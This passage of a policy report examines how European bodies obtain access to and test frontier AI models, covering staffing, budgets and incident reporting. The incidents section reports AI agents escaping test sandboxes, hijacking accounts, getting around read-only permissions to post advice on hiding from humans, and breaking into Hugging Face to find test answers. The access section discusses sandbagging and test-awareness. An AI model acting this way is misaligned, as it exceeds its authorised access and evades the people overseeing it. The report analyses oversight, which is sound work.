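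Fable 5 then returned worldwide, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. ENISA therefore went without Mythos 5 for roughly two more months, although the order that had blocked it was no longer in force. The cause may have been Anthropic's caution, unfinished security talks or quiet pressure from Washington. Such pressure is plausible because OpenAI had just limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government approved. Wingrove and Metz report that the administration had only requested this limit.

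### The G7 discussion of "trusted partners"

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Évian-les-Bains in France. Over dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed a way around the order with Lutnick. The United States would let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

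French President Emmanuel Macron argued at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, and he expected progress within weeks, Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports. Von der Leyen told the same meeting that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models, since their financial systems are connected. But the leaders did not agree on partners, according to Clubic, and Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

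If access were granted by country, France, Germany and Italy could negotiate for themselves as G7 members, while the other 24 member states would need the Commission to negotiate for them or would depend on a larger neighbour. If it were granted by company, a bank in Milan might have a model that no Italian authority could test. In either case, the partners would probably receive the model to defend themselves, and evaluators would need to negotiate wider access separately.

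The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would at least bind the government that can cut off access, which a contract with Anthropic cannot do. But Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, which was its reason for the June order.

### Limits of EU law and of national relationships

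Even if the AI Office had been able to enforce the AI Act in June, its powers would have been of little use against the US order. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos, Anthropic would have had to choose between risking an EU fine and breaking American export law, which can bring criminal penalties. Because Anthropic is based in San Francisco, it would almost certainly have obeyed the US order.

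CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes that the EU needs an AI Office able to evaluate cyberattack capabilities itself. It objects that ENISA had to spend weeks asking a private American company for permission to examine a threat to European infrastructure. In-house testers would help with released models, especially those whose weights anyone can download, but they would not have enabled the EU to obtain Mythos from the United States in June.

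National governments' access to models has also proved fragile. UK AISI had tested the original Mythos and Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic skipped its pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials were concerned that this pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such cases and called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

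One missed version is weak evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic's reasons are not public, and it may have considered 5.1 too small an update to need another outside test. Still, the episode shows that a developer can stop cooperating with even the most experienced institute, and that the institute has no legal way to make it continue.

### Levels of access

A developer can give an evaluator access to a model without letting the evaluator test what matters most. The most limited form of access is the public interface, where testers use the model as a customer would. They can find out how useful it is, how often it refuses dangerous requests and how easily someone could get around those refusals.

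The public interface is a poor way to measure a model's capabilities. Fable 5, for example, does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's chatbot passes those questions to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Wingrove and Metz. A tester who asked Fable to attack a network might therefore be measuring Opus's capabilities instead of Fable's.

To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators need a version of the model with the filters switched off and, ideally, without the training that teaches it to refuse. The results show what someone could do with the model after jailbreaking it. Evaluators should also test the protected version, because the difference in results shows how much the safeguards achieve.

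Many models write out internal reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide it or show users only a summary. Testers who can read the full text may notice that a model has recognised the test, found a way to cheat or decided to perform badly. But the reasoning does not reliably show why a model acted as it did, so a model may have behaved dishonestly even if its reasoning contains no sign of it.

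Evaluators who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can retrain it to see what a thief could make it do, and study its internal workings for signs of hidden abilities. They can also run it on their own computers, which matters for tests based on secret intelligence. If a national institute tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions. Anthropic, for example, says it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. An institute could ask for an exemption but would have to trust the company to honour it.

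Weights are also the hardest to obtain, because a leak would give away the developer's most valuable asset and let anyone run the model without safeguards. Article 92 of the AI Act mentions APIs, source code and other technical means, but not weights. The last column of this table is based on a reading of that wording, which no court has yet interpreted in a dispute over a frontier model.

| Level of access | What evaluators can test | Can the Commission demand it under Article 92? |
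|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ordinary behaviour, refusals and simple jailbreaks | Yes; the article names APIs |
| Version without safeguards | Dangerous capabilities, and how much the safeguards reduce them | Probably, if the developer has such a version; less clearly if it would have to make one |
| Internal reasoning | Cheating, awareness of the test and deliberate underperformance | Probably, as another technical means |
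| Weights | Retraining, internal workings and tests that the developer must not see | Uncertain; the developer could argue that supervised access on its own computers is enough |

Legally, the AI Office can demand more access than an institute can count on, but a voluntary agreement could give an institute more in practice. For instance, the institute could obtain a version of a model without safeguards months before release, when Article 92 may not yet apply. It could also make a new request whenever a test produced an unexpected result, whereas the Commission must state the purpose and reasons for each formal request.

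Evaluators also need time and a large computing allowance. An ordinary customer's usage limits could cut short a test like UK AISI's simulated network attack. An access agreement should therefore specify the computing allowance as well as the model version.

### The Commission's blueprint for structured access

In response to the Mythos dispute, the Commission promised in July to produce a European Blueprint for structured access, which it is writing with ENISA. The Blueprint is meant to set out how a developer that restricts a model with strong cyber capabilities could choose which European organisations receive it. According to the Commission, it should contain criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. It should also specify how secure an organisation must be before it receives a model, so that access does not create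 a danger.

Developers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that received a model could share what they learned. The Commission also wants a plan for the EU's response if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Separately, it will explore buying access jointly with member states.

The Blueprint will create no new obligations for developers. Anthropic could follow it because a single European process is easier than separate talks with 27 governments, but could also ignore it. The Commission links the Blueprint to the Code of Practice, which gives the Code's signatories a mild reason to use the Blueprint. A contingency plan would not have kept Mythos running in June, but it could have listed other models for hospitals and grid operators to use.

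The Commission's deadline for the Blueprint is the last quarter of 2026. In September it was still in preparation, according to Techzine, and no final text appears to be public. Its main purpose is to help European organisations defend themselves, so it would be most useful to the testing bodies if it also specified the access evaluators need, including access to a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, an institute could qualify as a national authority and still receive the same restricted model as a water company.

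### What explains UK AISI's advantage

UK AISI got access to Mythos months before ENISA did, for at least four possible reasons: it has skilled testers, it started early, its government is close to the United States, and it cannot punish developers. All four applied in April 2026, so we cannot tell from its early access which of them mattered.

Bitkom attributes access to skill, and this explanation fits the first months of the Mythos case. Grimm credits UK AISI with a large part in making Mythos's cyber capabilities known, and a developer that warns about its own model benefits when a government team confirms the warning. An early start also helps, since the institute and the companies have had since 2023 to agree on contracts and security rules. But UK AISI still had its skill and experience in September, when it did not get access to Mythos 5.1, so these advantages may be necessary but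 were not enough.

Closeness to the United States explains the pattern somewhat better, because the institute's access became less certain after the US government began to treat frontier models as a security asset. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the government asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. OpenAI's decision to share its cyber model with the AI Office in May, however, shows that a developer will sometimes cooperate with a body that has no special relationship with the US government.

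The same decision is evidence against the idea that developers avoid regulators, because OpenAI knew that the Commission would be able to fine it within three months. ENISA and the BSI cannot fine an AI developer for breaching the rules on models, yet one waited months for Mythos and the other had still not tested it in October. Lacking enforcement powers therefore does not guarantee access. It may still affect how much a developer tells its testers once they have the model, but how much developers tell them is not public.

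The United States provides the clearest sign that a government can use its power over developers to gain access to their models. According to Bove, after the two-week shutdown Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. It made this promise to the only government that had just shown it could turn the models off. The AI Office cannot expect the same treatment yet, because the US government is Anthropic's home government and a customer, and the Office has never ordered a developer to give it access to a model. But developers may take the Office's powers more seriously once it has used them.

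Several comparisons would help to separate the four explanations:

- Japan, Canada and Australia are close American allies, and their institutes do not regulate developers. If they received early access to new models despite having smaller teams, that would suggest that diplomacy matters more than skill.
- The German institute is new and small. If its access improved as it hired experienced testers, while relations with Washington stayed the same, that would support the argument from skill.
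- The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026. If OpenAI went on sharing its restricted models with the Office as readily as it did in May, enforcement powers would look like less of a deterrent. If it stopped, the case for a separate testing body would be stronger.
- UK AISI may or may not receive the next major version of Mythos before release. If it did, the missing 5.1 would look more like an exception than a change of policy.

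Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they know who asked for access to each model, how much they wanted and how much the developer gave them. The AI Office already has some of this information because it asked developers in August how much access they give external evaluators. It could publish a summary of the replies without revealing any company's secrets.

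## Where the staff, money and computing power are

Even with full access to a model, Europe needs people who can test it, and few can do this well. If they are scarce enough, Europe can staff only one strong centre, because each new institute would take people from the others. But several centres might attract people who would never work in Brussels, which would give Europe more testers overall.

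### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

Counts from the following weeks are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gives 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports an estimate of about 35, out of roughly 145 in the whole Office. Uuk notes that in late September the New York Times put the unit at about 40. The differences may come from departures or different ways of counting, but the unit does not appear to have grown much in the months around when its enforcement powers began.

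The Office may be getting more staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes recruitment shortly before August, and AP reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. That number is so close to the size of the existing unit that the 38 may be people who already work there.

The Office has missed its staffing targets before. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Around December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on applying the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In her answer the following June, Virkkunen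 still put the number at "more than 140", the size the Commission had announced for June 2024.

data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units in the Office, only two of which, for compliance and safety, mainly do supervision. Voss wanted more than 200 people applying the rules, while Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. Both figures are far above the current staffing level, but neither comes with a published calculation.

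### Why Brussels finds it hard to hire

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, attributes the office's hiring problems to pay, slow procedures and nationality. Recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax. That is a decent academic salary, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

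Staff also have to be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that this balance is probably an unwritten political wish rather than a rule. The Commission could therefore relax it for technical posts without changing the law.

The Office struggled to fill its senior posts too. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reported that after more than 100 days the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. By a similar stage, UK AISI had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories. The safety unit had no permanent head until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to tportal. He is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate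 in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He may be well suited to building legal cases, but if Bitkom is right that a famous technical leader attracts other experts, his appointment will do less for recruitment.

The Office has still hired some strong specialists, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI that year. The moves between the Office and UK AISI, though few, suggest that public testing bodies hire from one another.

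Other evidence suggests a second centre would also recruit new people. Siddhi Pal of interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that few AI experts have EU nationality, and that those in demand often go to the United States or to cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam instead of Brussels. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. An institute in Paris could therefore recruit a French researcher who does not want to move, and perhaps a Canadian whom the AI Office could not hire.

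Germany has not yet benefited in this way. Its institute began with staff from two existing authorities, so creating it moved expertise within the government but added little.

### Budgets and staff compared

The table gives the latest available figures and marks proposals that no government has adopted.

| Body | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | About 145, of whom 35 to 40 work in the safety unit (August and September 2026) | €46.5 million, reported in autumn 2025; period unclear |
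| UK AISI | Over 250 (June 2026); about 90 technical staff in August 2025 | £66 million a year, or about €76 million |
| INESIA | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |
| AISI Deutschland | Small core from two authorities; no number announced | None announced; proposals range from €60 million to €75 million a year or more |

A fair count of INESIA's staff would have to include the time that people at its four member organisations spend on its projects.

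The German figures are proposals from outside the government. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. On 27 October the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government did not yet have concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

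Even when governments provide money, outsiders may find it difficult to trace. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that only three of more than 80 items in the core budget of Germany's digital ministry clearly mention AI. The ministry says it has €80 million to promote the use of AI in government and business, slightly more than UK AISI's annual budget.

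Money is probably not the main obstacle. UK AISI costs about €300,000 a year per staff member, including salaries, research and everything else. Three institutes of its size would cost about €230 million a year, less than 1% of the €30 billion the EU hopes to raise for its AI computing centres. Governments could afford this if they thought it important, but they might not be able to fill the posts.

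### How legal form limits pay in Germany

German law makes it hard to compete for such people. A federal authority has to follow public-sector pay agreements. A separate rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, prevents other bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

Turning the institute into a GmbH, a company under private law, would give it more freedom from the pay agreements, but the second rule could still apply because the government would fund it. Pralle and colleagues explain that the special law for SPRIND, the innovation agency, lets it decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons, so that it can conclude contracts quickly.

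Suppose a good tester must answer an AI company's job offer within a week. An ordinary authority could offer only the standard salary. A GmbH without an exemption would probably need the government's permission to offer more, and the tester might accept the other job before permission came. A GmbH with SPRIND's freedom could make a higher offer the same day.

The SPRIND law also lets the agency carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years and move it between approved purposes. With a budget of €75 million, the AI institute could save up to €22.5 million if recruitment took longer than planned, or spend it on an urgent series of tests.

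Pralle and colleagues cite a report by Rise, a payroll company, that found pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45% since 2023. Bitkom thinks the institute's mission and technical quality would attract people more than money, but still wants it to be able to pay above the usual scale. It also wants the government to release funding only as the institute recruits top experts. Without permission to pay more, the institute could fail to recruit those experts and so not receive the funding it needs to hire them.

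### Computing power

Bitkom writes that UK AISI has preferential access to state computing resources, and the institute will also receive capacity from Nvidia. Agence Europe's account of Virkkunen's answer gives no figure for the AI Office's computing capacity or for evaluation contracts such as the Capgemini consortium's.

For some tests, computing costs little compared with staff. In its simulated network attack, UK AISI allowed Mythos up to a billion tokens across all its attempts. At an assumed price of €20 per million tokens, using the full billion would cost €20,000. An evaluator would have to run many such tests to spend as much on tokens as on a team of specialists.

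Evaluators need their own hardware to run a large open-weight model themselves, retrain a model or test it with secret information, which raises costs. The planned computing centres could help, but in late October the organisers extended the application deadline for the second time to let member states complete their budget procedures, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. A testing team needs only a small part of such a centre, so it would do better to seek time on existing European supercomputers than to wait.

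### Unfinished national authorities

National governments have also been slow to meet their existing duties. The AI Act required them to designate their competent authorities by August 2025. In November 2026 six countries still had none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Another ten had made only provisional choices that needed formal approval, the Commission confirmed to Politico, according to ot.gr.

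These delays reflect administrative readiness, not the ability to test models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a market surveillance authority mainly requests documents, evaluates AI systems and imposes fines. A government can give this job to an existing regulator that has never tested a frontier model. Conversely, all six countries without an authority do have experts, since each has at least one national on the Scientific Panel.

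A country that has not yet named a competent authority has nobody to receive its share of incident reports or to ask the Commission to use its powers over a developer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against governments that are late in naming one. Proceedings could force a government to name an authority but could not ensure that it does its job well.

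### How many testers Europe would need

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when duplication becomes too expensive. Suppose that developers release 12 major models a year and that evaluators test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and manipulation. Each test takes 12 expert-weeks, for example four people working for three weeks. An expert spends 20 weeks a year on these tests and the rest on writing new ones, other research and leave.

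A single centre would need 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 expert-weeks a year, or 29 people. If three institutes each tested everything, they would need 1,728 expert-weeks, or 87 people. If they divided the dangers among themselves, with one institute taking two, they would need 576 expert-weeks plus time for coordination, or 32 people if coordination added 10%.

The next table changes only the time per test. It rounds up to whole people at each institute.

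| Expert-weeks per test | One centre | Three institutes that each test everything | Three institutes that divide the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 29 | 87 | 32 |
| 36 | 87 | 261 | 96 |

The time per test affects the result most because it is the least certain input. A quick run of existing tasks might take a few days, while trying to get around a new model's safeguards could take a team months. If each test took 12 expert-weeks, three institutes that each tested everything would need about as many experts as UK AISI had technical staff in August 2025. That is ambitious but possible for the EU. If each test took 36 expert-weeks, they would need almost three times as many, which looks unrealistic for now.

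In the calculation's 12-week case, full duplication needs 58 more testers than a single centre. This would not weaken the single centre if those 58 were people who would never have joined it. Dividing the dangers among several centres needs only three more testers, which a little extra recruitment in Paris or Berlin would cover. Scarcity is therefore a good argument against full duplication but a weak one against several institutes that divide the work.

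Duplication can still be worth paying for, because one team may miss a danger. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a model's dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that every team misses it falls to 9% with two teams and 2.7% with three.

In practice, teams often make the same mistakes. They may use similar tests, receive the same restricted version of the model, or be fooled in the same way when the model deliberately performs badly. Suppose that half of each team's 30% chance of missing a danger comes from problems that make every team miss it. The chance that all of them miss it is then about 18% with two teams and 15% with three, so the third team adds very little. More teams also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with three teams.

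Extra teams also help when several developers release models at once. In the 12-week case, a single centre or a network that divides the work would have about seven or eight cyber specialists. If three models came out in the same week, those specialists would need more than a month to finish the cyber tests, even if they did nothing else. Three full institutes could test one model each in less than two weeks, then repeat one another's tests later.

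A compromise is to divide the dangers among the institutes but have a second institute repeat one test in four, giving priority to the most dangerous models and the least certain results. In the 12-week case, this would take about 39 people, seven more than dividing the work without repeats and fewer than half as many as duplicating every test. The second institute should design its own tasks and, where possible, get its own access to the model, because repeating the first team's test exactly would also repeat many of its mistakes.

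## Who is warned and who acts when a danger is found

A test that finds a danger protects people only if the result reaches someone who can act on it. The developer can delay the release, the AI Office can restrict the model, a software maker can repair the flaw that the model exploits, and a power station's operator can disconnect the machines at risk. The AI Office is in Brussels, but the authorities that know the power stations are in the national capitals, so warnings have to pass between them whoever runs the tests.

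### The official channels

News of AI dangers and cyberattacks can reach European authorities in four main ways.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives | How fast | What the recipient may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports (Article 55, AI Act) | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | What the Act's confidentiality rules allow |
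| Qualified alerts (Article 90, AI Act) | Scientific Panel | AI Office | No deadline | The Commission informs the AI Board before using its powers |
| Incident reports under NIS2 | Operators in 18 critical sectors | National CSIRT or cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | Warnings to other affected countries and ENISA, without the operator's business secrets |
| Intelligence channels | Security services | Partners they choose | Minutes, months or never | Only what the original source permits |

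Article 55 requires developers to report only after a serious incident. The AI Act defines this as an incident in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline applies if the company has not noticed what its agents are doing.

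The Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert without waiting for harm if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the Panel's reasons. If the Panel lacks information, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. An alert also needs a majority vote, so it is unlikely to be the quickest route. As of early December 2026, the Panel does not appear to have issued a public alert.

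NIS2 is much stricter about time. An operator has 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, and must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The national team should reply with initial advice within another 24 hours if it can. The crisis network EU-CyCLONe gets involved only in the largest incidents. The operator does not have to say which AI model the attacker used, and usually could not know.

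Security services can warn a minister within minutes, but no law requires them to warn another country. The EU Intelligence and Situation Centre depends largely on intelligence that member states choose to share.

Insiders can also approach the AI Office directly. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that staff and contractors can answer follow-up questions anonymously through the whistleblower tool's secure inbox. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer. The general complaints tool is less useful for frontier AI because it requires a name and excludes complaints about model developers' duties.

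The two mandatory reporting systems therefore do not cover the case that matters most to a testing body. If a model takes over a simulated power grid, nobody has suffered harm, so neither Article 55 nor NIS2 requires anyone to report an incident. The developer will have to describe the result in its Model Report, but the report may not arrive until just before release. A faster warning depends on a qualified alert, a voluntary message or an agreement made in advance.

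### The incidents of 2026

In May, OpenAI's agents caused at least three incidents that the public did not connect with the company until later. RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers, stopped registering new users for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed in September that its systems had infiltrated the site, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the systems had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

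On 13 May, OpenAI agents hijacked two user accounts on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and sent oddly formatted files to its servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that outside researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that the agents succeeded. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who discovered the activity months later, said that catching it in May could have prevented a much bigger attack in July. OpenAI has accepted that "some early signals" should have prompted an earlier response.

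In another May incident, thousands of agents visited an EU wiki for German programmers. They had permission to read the wiki but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. They got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages. Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница*, citing Euronews, reports that they shared answers to their tasks and advice on hiding from humans.

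The breach of Hugging Face began on 9 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the models' actions and found that other customers' models and data were unaffected.

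After this breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected its test environments to the internet when they should have been offline. The models got in through weak passwords or parts of the systems that required no password, so they didn't need any new flaws.

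In a Spanish case, by contrast, an outside attacker appears to have used an AI agent deliberately. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agent logged into an organisation's system, searched for weaknesses, altered personal data and viewed invoices. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, was still reviewing the organisation's account when it published the case on 14 September. It warned that such attacks leave defenders less time, but also that one case does not prove a trend.

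The German wiki is the clearest example of escaped agents affecting a system in the EU. The available accounts of the Hugging Face breach do not confirm damage to any other European system. The November open letter claims more, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic that month where the EU had been affected.

### Who in Europe knew, and when

A Commission official quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* says OpenAI and Anthropic told Brussels about the July incidents before they told the public, but gives no dates.

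According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI went public on 21 July. It therefore probably informed the Commission on 20 or 21 July, well within the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the five-day period started late, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

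Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the hijacking stayed secret for weeks. Researchers made it public on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. On Monday the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

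If OpenAI reported the incident soon after discovering it, the Commission also kept it from the public. If OpenAI reported it only after the researchers had published, the EU learned about an incident on its territory from volunteers. OpenAI later said it was working on rules for when and how to share such incidents.

| Incident | Who informed a European authority | When | What does not appear to be public |
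|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | No known report | Unknown | Whether the Commission knew before September |
| German wiki | OpenAI informed the Commission | By 7 September | The exact date, and whether anyone informed the German authorities |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI informed the Commission | Probably 20 or 21 July | Whether the Commission informed ENISA or national authorities |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic informed the Commission | By 30 July | Whether the Commission informed national authorities |
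| Spanish data breach | The affected organisation informed the AEPD | By 14 September | The model, and whether anyone informed the AI Office or its developer |

Reports reached Brussels in July, but there is no public account of what Brussels then passed on. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small European technology companies that described Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach as "silence". This is a little unfair, since Hugging Face had already published a warning and the Commission had no enforcement powers over model developers until August. Officials may also have warned national authorities privately. Still, a hospital's security team would have learned more from the news than from any European body.

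The Spanish case shows a different gap. The organisation reported the attack as a personal data breach, so the report went to the data protection authority (AEPD), which does not supervise frontier models. A developer might recognise the attack in its logs and block the user, but only if someone tells it which model the attacker used. The AI Office can look for similar attacks in other countries only if the AEPD shares the case.

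Developers may also have fewer duties than the July reports suggest. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents. One reason for doubt is that the law exempts testing before release, though Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out onto the internet is in the real world, but its developer can argue that no test was planned there. Until a court or the legislators settle this, the AI Office cannot be sure of receiving reports about unreleased models, which caused much of the trouble in 2026.

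### The Paris call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to improve the exchange of warnings. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with the US Treasury secretary and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris call.

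Seven companies signed the call, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is harder to tell which governments did. Finland's president confirmed his country's support, according to Libnanews. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but participants did not necessarily sign, so this does not show that the US government agreed. The call remains open to others.

The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers are to publish the known risks of their models and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and want to clarify who is liable when an incident causes large-scale harm across borders.

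For companies that sell powerful models in the EU, the AI Act's incident duties are already stronger than the call, which has no penalties. The call could add most where the Act is weakest, for example by getting developers to report incidents in unreleased models. But the published accounts do not say whom a company must warn or how soon, so a company that informed only its own government might claim to have kept its promise.

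France had already failed to get a firmer arrangement among governments. At ministerial meetings in September and October, it proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and wanted to wait for its own assessment. A White House official said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December and to promote the idea in Europe through INESIA and Inria. Without such an arrangement, Europe will continue to depend mainly on what American companies choose to report or are required to report by law.

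### A warning, hour by hour

The following example compares how the four views would handle the same discovery. The times are assumptions, chosen to show where delays arise.

A model is due for release in 120 hours. At hour 0, evaluators see it take over a simulated industrial controller, a small computer that opens valves and switches machines on and off. Water companies, factories and power stations across Europe use the same controller. The model has found a flaw in it that the manufacturer does not know about.

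The evaluators need six hours to repeat the attack and make sure the model has not cheated. Sending the result to another body takes two hours if both sides have already agreed how to share such findings. If they have not, lawyers and security officials need 24 hours first. A national CSIRT then needs six hours to write a warning and reach the operators in its country.

In the second row of the table, the German institute runs the test. It has an agreed channel to the German cybersecurity authority, whose staff work in the institute, but it has no such channel to anyone abroad.

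| Who leads | AI Office has the result | Time left before release | German operators have a warning | Portuguese operators have a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Hour 6 | 114 hours | Hour 38 | Hour 38 |
| National institutes | Hour 32 | 88 hours | Hour 14 | Hour 38 |
| Network with agreed rules | Hour 8 | 112 hours | Hour 14 | Hour 14 |
| Separate EU body | Hour 32 | 88 hours | Hour 38 | Hour 38 |

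**The AI Office leads.** Its testers confirm the result at hour 6 and can call the developer at once. Most developers would probably agree to wait, since a release that led to attacks on water supplies would ruin them. If the developer refuses, the Commission can threaten a restriction. But it would need the urgent procedure to act before hour 120, and the developer could dispute the Commission's powers over an unreleased model.

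The delay comes in warning the operators, because the AI Office spends 24 hours deciding how much of the developer's confidential information it may give to the national CSIRTs. The Office also does not know which plants use the controller or whether they have other protection, so it gives every plant the same priority in its warning.

**If national institutes lead**, German operators get the warning at hour 14, and it can draw on secret knowledge of which plants matter most. The institute keeps the full record classified and spends a day preparing a summary for other countries, so a Portuguese water company waits until hour 38 and receives less detail.

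If the developer will not delay the release, the institute needs the AI Office's help, but its agreement with the developer may not let it share the result. In that case the AI Office would learn of the result from the Model Report, perhaps a few hours before release, instead of at hour 32.

Unequal warnings are dangerous because attackers can move from one country to the next. In October 2026 a cyberattack on refrigeration systems hit about 700 French shops, spoiling food and causing fires. France blamed Iran. Early the next month, unexplained disruptions hit food retailers in Ireland, Belgium and Sweden, according to The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security*. Investigators have not confirmed a link between the cases, and the Tribune report does not suggest that the attackers used AI. But if the same group was responsible, a good French warning in the few weeks between the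 incidents could have helped the other countries.

**A network shares the work.** The evaluators fill in a summary, using a format the members have already agreed on. The AI Office, the other institutes and all the national CSIRTs receive it at hour 8. By hour 14, operators in Germany and Portugal have been warned, and the AI Office is already talking to the developer.

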